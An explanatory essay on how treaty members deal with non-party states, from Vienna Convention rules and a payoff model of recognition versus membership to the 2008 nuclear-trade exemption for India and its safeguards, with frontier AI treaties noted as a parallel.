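# Engaging states outside a treaty: legitimacy, incentives to join and real controls, from nuclear trade to frontier AI

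## States outside a treaty and the ways of dealing with them

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Some states stay out but follow the rules anyway, and a few of these ask for the benefits members get, such as permission to buy controlled technology or a share of a regulated catch of fish. The members must then decide how to respond. India is the best-known case. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which every member except five renounces nuclear weapons. India built such weapons, committed itself to preventing their further spread, and sought the power reactors that members can buy. The drafters of treaties on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the work of developing them) face the same decision about any state that declines to sign.

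### How a state joins, and where that leaves the rest

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty, but it obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, often given after a vote in parliament.

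A state that did not sign a treaty can join by accession, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as accepting the chance to join a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification. The negotiating states can open accession to all states or only to a limited number, and if the treaty does not say who may accede, a new state needs their agreement. A state for which the treaty is in force is a party, or member. Every other state is a non-party, or outsider, including one that has signed but not ratified.

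The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, in force since 1980, sets out the rules on states outside a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third state" without that state's consent. The scholarly commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and treats it as the counterpart of the duty to keep agreements. If treaty obligations come from consent, a state that has not consented has none. According to the commentary, the rule is not absolute.

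Under Article 35, an outsider takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and the outsider accepts it expressly in writing. For a right, Article 36 requires only the outsider's assent, which the law presumes until the state indicates otherwise. A state that exercises such a right must meet the conditions attached to it, so members can lawfully offer an outsider a benefit that depends on its conduct. Under Article 37, an obligation can change only with the consent of the parties and the outsider, unless they have agreed otherwise, whereas the parties can withdraw a right unless they meant it to be irrevocable. Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can become customary law, which then binds outsiders as custom.

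Many arrangements with outsiders never involve these articles, because the members decide, as a matter of policy, whether to sell. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on states that refuse to join a treaty. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to secure nuclear materials, tighten export controls and criminalise illicit trade. In *Universal Compliance*, a non-proliferation strategy published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Perkovich, Mathews and colleagues (2005) point out that the Council framed these duties under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes them obligatory. They therefore apply to UN members that never joined the NPT. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a resolution.

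### Why states are outside

Some states could join a treaty on ordinary terms but choose not to. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, mention Switzerland, which stayed out of the United Nations until 2002. States may refuse because of cost, domestic politics or a tradition of staying apart, and any of these can change.

India, Israel and Pakistan could join the NPT only by disarming, because the treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that tested a device before 1967. Perkovich and colleagues call that demand unrealistic because Pakistan will not give up its weapons unless India does, India will not unless China does, and China will not unless the United States and Russia do. The three governments broke no promise by arming themselves, since they had made none, but Perkovich and colleagues argue that their position outside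 the treaty still weakens the whole system "in varying degrees".

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it cannot join a treaty that is open only to states the United Nations recognises. Its case is important. Perkovich and colleagues list it among the places that ended a nuclear weapon programme, or stopped considering one, after 1970.

These differences affect what pressure can achieve. Withholding benefits may persuade a government that is merely reluctant to join. It will do little to sway a government that believes the terms of joining would destroy the country, and it cannot bring in a territory that has no right to join.

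### From exclusion to a named exception

Members have a range of treatments to choose from. The terms vary from treaty to treaty, and the table gives the usual pattern.

| Treatment | What the outsider gets | What members ask |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing; in the stricter form members also refuse to trade with it in the regulated goods | Full membership |
| Observer status | A seat at meetings and usually the right to speak, without a vote | Little beyond an application and an interest in the subject |
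| Accepted adherence | Better treatment, such as relief from sanctions, on the strength of its own declaration that it will follow the rules | A public pledge and national practice to match, often without inspection |
| Cooperating status | A limited share of members' benefits, usually for a fixed period | Keeping the members' rules, supplying data and applying again when the period ends |
| Named exception | A particular benefit otherwise closed to outsiders, granted to one state by name | Whatever the members negotiate with that state |

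Everything below observer status in the table is a form of recognition, in which the members give a non-party some benefit of membership because of how it behaves. Cooperating status and a named exception may bring much the same benefits, but they differ in how open they are to other states. Where members publish criteria, any outsider can read them, meet them and apply. After a named exception, the next applicant has to guess whether it falls short on conduct or on political ties to the members.

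### What legitimacy means here

That worry about friends is about legitimacy, which has two senses. In the normative sense, Buchanan and Keohane write, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who keep them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right. An institution can be legitimate in only one of these senses. For example, a fair commission may be unpopular, and members may accept an unfair one out of habit.

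Legitimacy matters to compliance because it gives people and states a reason to follow even rules they dislike. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club, where someone who has agreed to the rules has reason to keep them whatever she thinks of any particular rule. They grant that states often comply out of self-interest, but argue that support based on moral reasons may be more stable because interests shift and threats are not always credible.

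Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent alone does not make a treaty legitimate. Many consenting governments are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state's consent to joining the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary when staying out would do it so much harm. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. They keep the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights as a presumptive requirement, and add three substantive criteria. An institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do markedly better, which they call comparative benefit. And it must have integrity, meaning no glaring gap between its conduct and its own procedures and goals. The more of these criteria an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its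 claim to legitimacy. They also ask for openness, including public reasons for controversial decisions, since people outside an institution can rarely check for themselves whether it meets the three criteria.

Buchanan and Keohane use examples such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Security Council, and they do not discuss how members should treat outsiders. Their criteria still apply reasonably well to that question, and they match what people commonly look for in an institution: fair procedure, equal treatment and results. But the criteria conflict. On integrity, Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s systematically relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Treaty members who waive a rule for a well-connected outsider are open to the same criticism. Comparative benefit, however, is a reason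 to make the exception, because a treaty against the spread of a dangerous technology works badly if some of the main holders of that technology remain under no control.

### The case against recognition

Opponents of recognition begin with what the treaty's members gave up. Perkovich and colleagues recount that in 1995, 173 states reaffirmed, this time indefinitely, that they would forgo nuclear weapons, and in return the five nuclear powers reaffirmed their promise to eliminate their arsenals eventually. Brazil and South Africa both ended programmes of their own, and an official from either country can fairly ask why a state that kept its bombs should have the reactors as well. *Why a New Strategy?*, the opening chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Universal Compliance*, describes non-proliferation as "a set of bargains whose fairness must be self-evident" if most countries are to support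 enforcement. Buchanan and Keohane similarly observe that people care whether a pollution regime shares its burdens fairly, as well as whether it cleans the air.

The objection also concerns what governments will do in future. If good conduct outside a treaty brings the same benefits as membership, a government that has not yet joined does better to wait and bargain. The next section uses a payoff model to analyse this choice. Governments already in the treaty may also have second thoughts. In 2005, Perkovich and colleagues reported that some Brazilian and Japanese political leaders were openly suggesting that their countries reconsider the nuclear option, but attributed this to doubts about the regime in general. Their report is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rewarding outsiders.

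An outsider's good conduct may also not last. Unless it has accepted an obligation in some other form, an outsider that keeps the rules today can stop tomorrow without breaking any law. Because it never agreed to the rules, it lacks a member's reason to follow them when they become inconvenient. Members therefore make a poor trade if they reward its conduct with something hard to take back, such as a finished reactor.

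### The case for judging conduct

Defenders of engagement reply that members have not always complied with the treaty either. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all joined the NPT. South Korea, also a member, had to admit that its engineers had produced highly enriched uranium and weapon-grade plutonium outside IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material is going to weapons. A member can also lawfully acquire most of what it needs for a bomb for stated peaceful purposes, then leave the treaty without penalty. Cirincione (2005), in *Enforcing Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, complained that governments had for years focused too much on collecting signatures and too little on getting compliance.

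Much of the danger came from outside the treaty. A network under the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold bomb designs and equipment to buyers that included North Korea, Iran and Libya, and according to Perkovich and colleagues many of its activities violated no existing law. Members who refuse to discuss export controls with Pakistan until it joins leave that gap open for as long as it stays out, which could be a very long time given the chain from Islamabad to Washington that Perkovich and colleagues describe. On this view, having an inspector in some of an outsider's reactors is worth more than the state's absence from a conference, because people's safety depends on where the material is and who is counting it.

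*Universal Compliance* is the fullest statement of this position for the nuclear case. It defines compliance as "actual performance", and universal means that the norms also apply to companies, individuals and states that have not joined the treaty. It calls on governments to stop demanding that India, Israel and Pakistan disarm before everyone else. Instead, the three would accept all the non-proliferation obligations of the five recognised nuclear powers. They would meet the highest standards for controlling exports and securing materials, reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies, and refrain from testing. If they failed, they would face the same kinds of sanctions and political pressure as others. They would eliminate their arsenals as and when the five eliminated theirs.

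The proposal concedes a good deal to the other side. The three states would get help securing nuclear material and making reactors safer, but no new reactors. Suppliers would keep to their 1992 agreement not to sell reactors to countries that operate nuclear facilities without international safeguards. The outsiders would take on duties, but the main commercial reward would still be reserved for states that had renounced nuclear weapons.

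It is harder to see why India would have accepted. The offer withheld what India was asking for, and relief from a demand it had ignored for decades was a poor substitute. The standard was also weaker than it sounds, since the authors acknowledged that the five powers showed little genuine interest in dismantling their arsenals. Washington later negotiated a nuclear deal with India, and in an updated edition, Perkovich, Mathews and Cirincione (2007) counted that deal among the developments challenging the regime's future.

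### Three tests

The two arguments differ partly over values and partly over facts, and the facts vary from case to case. The objection that recognition rewards waiting is strongest for a state that could join immediately, and has almost no force for a territory that cannot join at all. The case for engagement depends on the conduct that engagement produces. Three tests help to distinguish these cases.

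The test of legitimacy has two parts, one for each sense of the word. The first is whether members and other states came to see the treaty as less fair. Objections and demands for the same treatment are evidence that they did. The second is whether the members could justify what they did with public reasons and on terms open to any state in the same position.

The effect of recognition on the incentive to join is harder to observe because it depends on what would have happened without recognition. If an outsider was never going to join, recognition cannot have deterred it. Other states may still have drawn a lesson from its success in gaining recognition from outside the treaty, so the test has to cover them too.

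Evidence of real controls consists of inspections, limits or export laws that came into being only after the arrangement. A pledge counts for less than a law, and a law for less than an inspected facility. Measures count for very little if the outside state would have taken them anyway, or if they cover only the facilities it does not mind showing.

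## How the treatment of outsiders changes the decision to join

A government deciding whether to join a treaty compares what it would get as a member with what it can get outside, and recognition improves what it can get outside. Depending on the terms and the state, recognition may lead a government to stay out when it would otherwise have joined, or it may bring inspectors into a country that would otherwise have none. A small model with invented numbers shows when each happens.

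### The model

Suppose a treaty gives its members access to something valuable, such as reactor fuel or advanced chips, and that this access is worth b to each state. In return, a member keeps the treaty's limits, which costs it c, and accepts inspection, which costs it v. Membership also has a political cost, s, which covers whatever a government loses by the act of joining, such as votes at home or the dignity of a country that has refused for decades. A member's payoff is

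b − c − v − s.

A recognised outsider gets a share q of the access, keeps the same limits as a member and accepts a share i of the inspection. It never joins, so it does not pay s, and its payoff is

qb − c − iv.

An outsider with no deal gets f, the value of carrying on with neither the access nor the limits. These payoffs leave out the safety that the treaty produces for the whole world, because a state enjoys nearly all of it whether or not it joins.

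Let b = 10, c = 4, v = 2 and f = 2. State A finds joining politically easy (s = 1), while state B finds it very hard (s = 5).

| Choice | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 2 |
| Membership | 3 | −1 |
| Recognition with half the inspection, q = 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Recognition with full inspection, q = 0.85 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without recognition, A joins and B stays out. If the members offer 90 percent of the access for half the inspection, B accepts, but A also prefers this deal to membership. If they require full inspection and offer a share of access, q, between 0.8 and 0.9, the deal is worth between 2 and 3. B accepts because that is more than it gets with no deal, and A remains a member because membership is worth 3 to it.

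In general, A stays a member as long as (1 − q)b is greater than s + (1 − i)v. That is, the access that outsiders do not get must be worth more to A than the combined burden of the political cost and the inspection that outsiders avoid. Full inspection of outsiders is therefore not essential. A deal with half the inspection and q = 0.75 would also give A a payoff of 2.5, and A would turn it down.

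The range of deals that members can offer depends on f. If f rises to 3, B will reject any deal worth less than 3 and A will leave for any deal worth more than 3, so no deal can attract B and still leave A better off as a member. A then gains nothing from joining, even if recognition does not exist. An outsider that values unrestricted AI development very highly would have a high f.

A treaty with many members has less room to set terms for outsiders than the example suggests. If we add a state C, with s = 1.8, which earns 2.2 as a member, full inspection has to come with a q between 0.8 and 0.82, or C will leave. The least enthusiastic member limits what members can offer to all outsiders on published terms. An exception for a named state avoids this limit because C cannot claim it, but it invites accusations of favouritism.

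Recognition hurts the treaty members when states that would otherwise have joined choose it as a less demanding alternative, but it helps when it brings controls to states that would never join. The same offer can have both effects, so the members need terms that states in the second group will accept and those in the first will refuse.

### Free-riding and penalties

In the model, a treaty that has nothing to withhold from outsiders has b = 0, and no state joins. Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties, where outsiders breathe the same air as members. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models of agreements that no third party can enforce. One determines the number of members and the terms together, and the other has the same countries face the choice repeatedly. Both indicate that when many countries share a resource,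 an agreement can do little better than each country acting alone.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows why climate coalitions stay small. A country acting only in its own interest sets a carbon price equal to the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its share of the world economy. Ten equal countries would therefore each set a tenth of the efficient price, and with countries' actual sizes the average is about 12 percent. Two countries can do better by agreeing to count each other's damage. As more join, however, the agreed price rises further above what any of them would choose alone, so a member saves a great deal by leaving, while the remaining members reduce their own efforts only somewhat. In Nordhaus's simple model, only coalitions of two or three hold together, so ten identical countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient price.

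That result depends on the assumptions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, a CESifo working paper, finds that stable agreements can be significantly larger once the model includes trade in fuel and consumer goods. According to the paper, a larger membership is an improvement only if it cuts total emissions further.

Members can also lower f by penalizing states that stay out. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty includes a minimum participation clause, under which it takes effect only once enough states have joined. If the threat works, members don't have to impose the sanctions. The best-known attempt to use such a threat is the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders.

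Nordhaus estimated how large a penalty would get countries to join a climate agreement. In his proposed club, members keep a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of 2 percent or more brought every region in. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent achieved over 90 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. At $100, most regions chose to face the tariff rather than join, even when it was 10 percent. When Nordhaus started with a coalition of the countries that originally had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and applied no penalty, the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

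Nordhaus's example of the United States shows what drives these results. At $25 a ton and with no tariff, the country is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff and the other rich countries already in, it is $44.1 billion better off inside. About 70 percent of that difference comes from what the United States gains by taxing the countries still outside, and those gains shrink as others join. Once every other country is in, the only remaining incentive to join is the penalty for staying out. With a 2 percent tariff, Nordhaus puts that penalty at $10 billion a year for the United States, not much more than the $8.2 billion benefit of staying out. He also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because the treaty would amend trade law to forbid it.

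Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, are less optimistic about an outright embargo. In their model, an embargo stabilises a global agreement under some conditions but can also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much countries differ. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

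Recognition does not fit easily into Nordhaus's club. He wants an all-or-nothing penalty so that each country has just two options, and recognising outsiders would add a third. He says that tariffs in proportion to conduct would lead to different outcomes. He does make an exception for poor countries, which would take on the obligations once their income per person passed a threshold. Any state can check whether it meets such a criterion, and few would keep their incomes low to qualify. His results at $100 a ton also suggest that the question of recognition is likely to arise when a treaty is demanding. The cost of keeping the limits climbs steeply as they tighten, while the penalty stays the same, so such a treaty will probably have outsiders whatever its members threaten.

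### Different terms for different states

A treaty offers the same terms to all states, or at least to all states in the same class. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) explains why the nuclear powers combined such a treaty with separate deals. Verdier treats the NPT as a contract in which the nuclear powers offer benefits in exchange for other states' promises not to arm. The benefits must be enough to persuade the state that gives up the most by joining, among those the treaty is meant to attract, so every other signatory gets more than it needed. Separate deals avoid this excess, but each one takes time and effort to negotiate.

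The nuclear powers concede least when they combine the treaty's general terms with deals tailored to particular states. States that give up little by renouncing the bomb, such as Mexico or Senegal, join on the treaty's terms alone. States that give up more also get a tailored deal, usually a security guarantee. The United States stopped South Korea from buying a French plant for separating plutonium by promising to keep American troops in the country and threatening to cut off supplies for a reactor under construction. If a state would need more in return for renouncing the bomb than its promise is worth to the nuclear powers, they leave it outside the treaty and penalise it.

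Verdier's extra payments go to states that join. In the payoff model, B would need an extra 3 to become a member, bringing its total benefits to 13. Under recognition with full inspection, B would accept the same limits for benefits of just over 8. The difference of 5 is the political damage B would suffer from joining but not from recognition. If members care only about controls, recognition is the better choice because it achieves them with fewer benefits. If they also value B's signature, perhaps because B's neighbours are watching, the extra benefits may be worth providing.

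His model cannot assess recognition directly, because it allows a state only to disarm or not. A state that keeps its weapons but opens some of its reactors to inspectors would count as a complete failure. This may be why he thought India could be brought in only if the five nuclear powers cut their own arsenals, and he thought those cuts would undermine the guarantees that kept other states from arming.

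Verdier tested the theory using the dates when countries ratified the NPT. A long-running rivalry with another state lowered a country's rate of ratification by 41 percent, and a superpower's defence guarantee raised it by 71 percent. Guarantees under the Rio Pact, which covers Latin America, were an exception that he does not really explain. From 1977 to 1991, the exporting countries were divided over what to sell and could no longer penalise outsiders effectively, and ratification ran at about half the rate of the years before and after. This result, the most relevant to recognition, fits the prediction that better conditions outside a treaty slow joining. However, the exporters reunited just as the Cold War ended. Verdier acknowledges the overlap, and his data cannot separate the two effects.

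### Admitting states in sequence

Members can leave some questions until after a treaty begins. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) studied agreements that begin with the states keenest to cooperate and admit others later. Treaties usually face a trade-off between breadth and depth, since rules tend to be weaker when more states have to agree on them. If a small group sets demanding rules first, newcomers have to accept them as they stand, and the procedures for changing the rules make them hard to weaken. Downs and colleagues argue that this order greatly reduces the trade-off, and they assess the claim against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The European Union can withhold a very large market from outsiders, so a treaty with less to offer may have more difficulty attracting newcomers on those terms.

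Recognition can interfere with this process. Suppose more suppliers join and access becomes worth 14 instead of 10. Without a deal, B would now join, because it would get 3 as a member and 2 outside. But if B already has recognition with full inspection and q = 0.85, the value of its deal has also risen, to 5.9, so terms that were safe at the start now keep it outside. Members can prevent this by fixing the amount of access instead of the share. If B's access stayed at its original value of 8.5, the deal would still give B 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by joining. An expiry date would give members a chance to make the same correction.

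### States that hide what they would accept

So far the members have known which state is A and which is B. Verdier similarly assumes that everyone knows how burdensome compliance would be for each state, to keep his model simple. In practice, A can claim that its parliament would never ratify the treaty. If that claim secures recognition with half the inspection, A's payoff is 4 instead of 3.

The simplest defence is to offer terms that A would refuse, such as full inspection with q below 0.9. The members then do not need to know who is bluffing. If they want to offer B better terms, they need evidence of how politically difficult joining would be for B. Taiwan's inability to join many treaties is well documented, and nobody could fake it. A long refusal is also evidence, because a state that would gain by joining loses by staying out. A loses 1 for every year it holds out with no deal,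 and gains 1 for every year of the better deal afterwards. If it gives future years the same weight as the present, bluffing leaves it better off only if the deal lasts longer than the wait. Recognising only long-standing outsiders would deter most bluffers, but it would also leave B without inspectors in the meantime.

Some governments have not made up their minds, so they are not bluffing. Solingen (1995), in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, calls such states "fence sitters" and uses domestic politics to explain their behaviour. For them s is not fixed and could fall after an election. A permanent deal negotiated with a hostile government might then give its friendlier successor a reason to stay out.

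Solingen also separates formal commitment from effective commitment, noting that "Iraq is no Costa Rica" although both had ratified the NPT. A state can pretend to be a willing member as easily as it can pretend to be a reluctant outsider. Verdier's model suggests that penalties on outsiders make false membership more likely, because they push in states that find the rules costly and are therefore harder to deter from cheating. He concludes that members who raise the penalty for staying out must also raise the penalty for cheating. An openly reluctant outsider under full inspection may be safer than a member that joined because of such penalties.

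### Precedent and resentment

Other governments will study the terms B gets. Suppose a treaty with ten members like A gives B 90 percent of a member's access for half the inspection. If all ten members then obtain the same terms, eleven states keep the limits instead of ten, but total inspection falls from 10 units (one per member) to 5.5, which nearly halves the members' ability to check compliance.

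Calling the deal an exception helps only if other states believe it. A state like A that has not yet joined can join for a guaranteed payoff of 3, or hold out for a deal worth 4 and risk ending up with 2. Holding out is worthwhile if it thinks its chance of getting the deal is better than even. One exception may not convince it that its chances are that good, but a second probably would.

Bargaining over individual terms can also destabilize the agreement among members. Nordhaus illustrates this with three regions that share a gain of 300 and decide by majority. An equal split gives each 100, but two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. That region can then make one of the others a better offer, and so on. No division is stable, which is one reason he prefers a single carbon price for all members over separately negotiated targets.

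These calculations assume that a member cares only about its own payoff, but it may also resent what B has been given. Let r be the loss A assigns to this insult. Once r exceeds 1, A is better off leaving, even if the members never offer it B's deal. It then falls back on f and keeps no limits, so the treaty loses more than if A had moved to recognised status.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* points out that members can withdraw their consent to a treaty, so its survival depends on their attitudes and perceptions. Kaplow (2014) adds that many agreements are bargains in which one state's willingness to comply can depend on whether the others comply. His argument concerns violations by members, but it would also apply to recognition of an outsider if members saw that reward as a breach of the same bargain.

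The statistical evidence for such effects is thin. Verdier found no sign that countries ratified the NPT faster as membership grew, which counts against a general urge to conform. But joining and leaving may have different causes, and in his data only North Korea had withdrawn its ratification. With so few departures, resentment is more likely to show in members' objections and refusal to accept new duties.

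## India and the nuclear non-proliferation regime

In 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to sell reactors and uranium to India, although it had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. They made this exemption for India by name. Enough years have passed to judge how it affected inspections and how other governments responded.

### The treaty's bargain and the exporters' rule

The NPT has two classes of member. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states acquire them. Every other member promises in Article II never to make or acquire such weapons, and in Article III to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, Article IV protects access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

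India counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it held its first nuclear test in 1974, after the treaty's 1967 cut-off (Ramachandran 2005). To join, it would have to disarm and open every nuclear plant to inspectors. India refused partly for security, since neighbouring China already had the bomb. Indian governments also objected to the treaty's division of states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) reaffirmed India's commitment to a "universal, non-discriminatory and total" elimination of nuclear weapons.

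The NPT requires safeguards on whatever a member sells to a non-nuclear-weapon state, but a state outside the treaty could still buy an inspected reactor and make bombs with an uninspected one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to close such gaps. Exporting countries set it up after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Group is informal and had 45 participating governments in 2008; it now has 48. They adopt guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws. In 1992 they agreed to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear material was under safeguards, including material it had produced itself. The NPT's members endorsed the same condition in 1995, in the package of decisions that made the treaty permanent.

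### What India promised and what it received

The exporters' rule shut India out of most nuclear trade, and World Politics Review's *India’s Latest IAEA Deal Too Little, Too Late to Undo NPT Damage* describes India's need for uranium as desperate. On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced reciprocal commitments. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), which analysts call the separation plan, sets out the details. Congress changed American law in 2006. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008, and the exporters exempted India from their rule on 6 September, working from an American draft.

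| India's pledge | What India did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate civil from military plants | Issued its plan in 2006 and carried it out in phases | India alone decides which plants count as civil |
| Put the civil plants under safeguards | Brought an agreement into force in May 2009 and offered 14 of 22 power reactors | Eight power reactors, the fast breeders and the enrichment plants stay outside |
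| Accept an Additional Protocol, which normally gives inspectors more information and access | Brought one into force in July 2014 | India's version deals with exports and opens no further sites |
| Continue its halt on nuclear tests | Has not tested since 1998 | The halt is national policy, and India has not signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
| Control nuclear exports and follow the suppliers' lists | Passed a law in May 2005 and adopted the lists | India enforces the rules without outside inspection |
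| Work for a treaty ending production of nuclear material for weapons | Says it supports one | No such treaty exists, and India continues production |

India mostly promised to continue its existing practices on testing and exports, and its Ministry of External Affairs listed these commitments as already fulfilled. India's export law predates the joint statement by two months, and Security Council Resolution 1540 had required every UN member to have such a law since 2004. The exemption did lead India to place more reactors under safeguards, accept the Additional Protocol and agree to the 2010 closure of CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 test.

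The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) exempts India from the Group's rule on comprehensive safeguards on the basis of steps that India has "voluntarily taken". Any participating government may sell India reactors, fuel and related goods for civil plants under IAEA safeguards. The Group's special controls still apply to technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. The governments tell one another about approved sales at each plenary meeting and consult if any of them thinks circumstances require it. The text has no expiry date. It also makes no direct reference to future nuclear tests, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported, although the American law of 2006 ends US cooperation if India tests.

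The United States also promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of the reactors. If deliveries stopped, it would join India in calling on suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, objected in *NSG Membership* (2011) that the NPT's non-nuclear members had never received such assurances, although all of them had renounced weapons. A large reserve also weakens the quickest penalty suppliers could impose if India conducts another nuclear test, which is to stop deliveries.

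Goldschmidt thought India should have received less cooperation than non-nuclear members do, with access to the safest reactors, for example, but not to sensitive fuel technology. The payoff model in the previous section supports him, because an outsider that escapes part of the inspection should also get visibly less access. India got more than a member does on fuel guarantees. The agreement with Washington also gave general consent to reprocessing, but Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, notes that the later arrangement limited it to two new plants under IAEA safeguards, which India had yet to build.

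In practice, India gained mainly uranium. By 2015 ten countries besides the United States had signed nuclear agreements with India, including the uranium exporters Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan and Namibia. Private reactor builders stayed away because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to stringent penalties in the event of an accident. PTI's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) quotes the head of the American industry's trade body lamenting that "20 years have gone by". She hopes the SHANTI Act, which eases the liability rules, will revive the trade. India has 8.78 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and plans to reach 100 by 2047.

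### Reactors inside and outside safeguards

Before the deal, the IAEA inspected four Indian power reactors, two at Tarapur and two in Rajasthan. Two more, at Kudankulam, were under construction with Russian help and would have come under safeguards anyway as a condition of supply. Excluding these six, John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, calculates in *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive* (2015) that the deal added eight reactors. He also notes that listing a plant for safeguards is irreversible.

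The Indian government preferred to count capacity, and said that the share under safeguards would rise from 19 percent to 65 percent by 2014. Much of that increase comes from Kudankulam. The eight reactors that India kept out of safeguards add up to 2,400 megawatts, based on the sizes given in *Nuclear separation plan* (Varadarajan, 2006). If they made up the remaining 35 percent, the whole fleet came to nearly 6,900 megawatts. The eight reactors that the deal brought under inspection have 220 megawatts each, and together make up about 26 percent of that total.

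The reactors India left outside international inspection are at Madras, Tarapur and Kaiga. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) estimates that they could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year. At the same rate, the eight newly inspected reactors could produce about 940 kilograms, so the deal brought a substantial potential source of bomb material under inspection but left a larger one outside. India also excluded its two fast breeders, reactors designed to produce more fuel than they consume. The larger one could produce up to 140 kilograms a year of weapon-grade plutonium, which is much easier to use in a weapon than reactor-grade plutonium.

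India chose which nuclear plants to open to inspectors, and its choice kept them out of the places most useful to inspect. Its plan excludes any plant whose inspection would harm national security, and any plant inside a larger site of strategic importance, even if the plant itself does no military work. In 2006 a journalist asked the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission whether the weapons programme needed plutonium from civilian reactors as well as from research reactors. He said it did need more, "Not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors."

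India has continued to place more facilities under safeguards. Kalyanaraman, answering a reader's question for an Indian defence institute, counted 13 reactors and eight other facilities under safeguards, with a fourteenth reactor in extended shutdown. The index to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists further additions from 2017 to January 2023. India has promised to submit all future civilian power reactors to safeguards, but it alone has the right to decide which reactors are civilian.

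### How material can cross the line

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) sets strict terms for plants on the list. Inspectors have a right of access at all times to any reactor that could produce more than 60 kilograms of plutonium a year, and by the panel's figures a 220-megawatt Indian reactor produces nearly twice that. Safeguards on a plant end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, and India cannot terminate the agreement by itself. An NPT member can leave the treaty on three months' notice, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lapses when it leaves. In this respect, the eight Indian reactors are under a firmer obligation than most reactors in member states.

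According to the preamble of India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. The agreement does not define these measures. India could cite the phrase in a dispute, but the operative articles contain no right to withdraw a reactor from safeguards.

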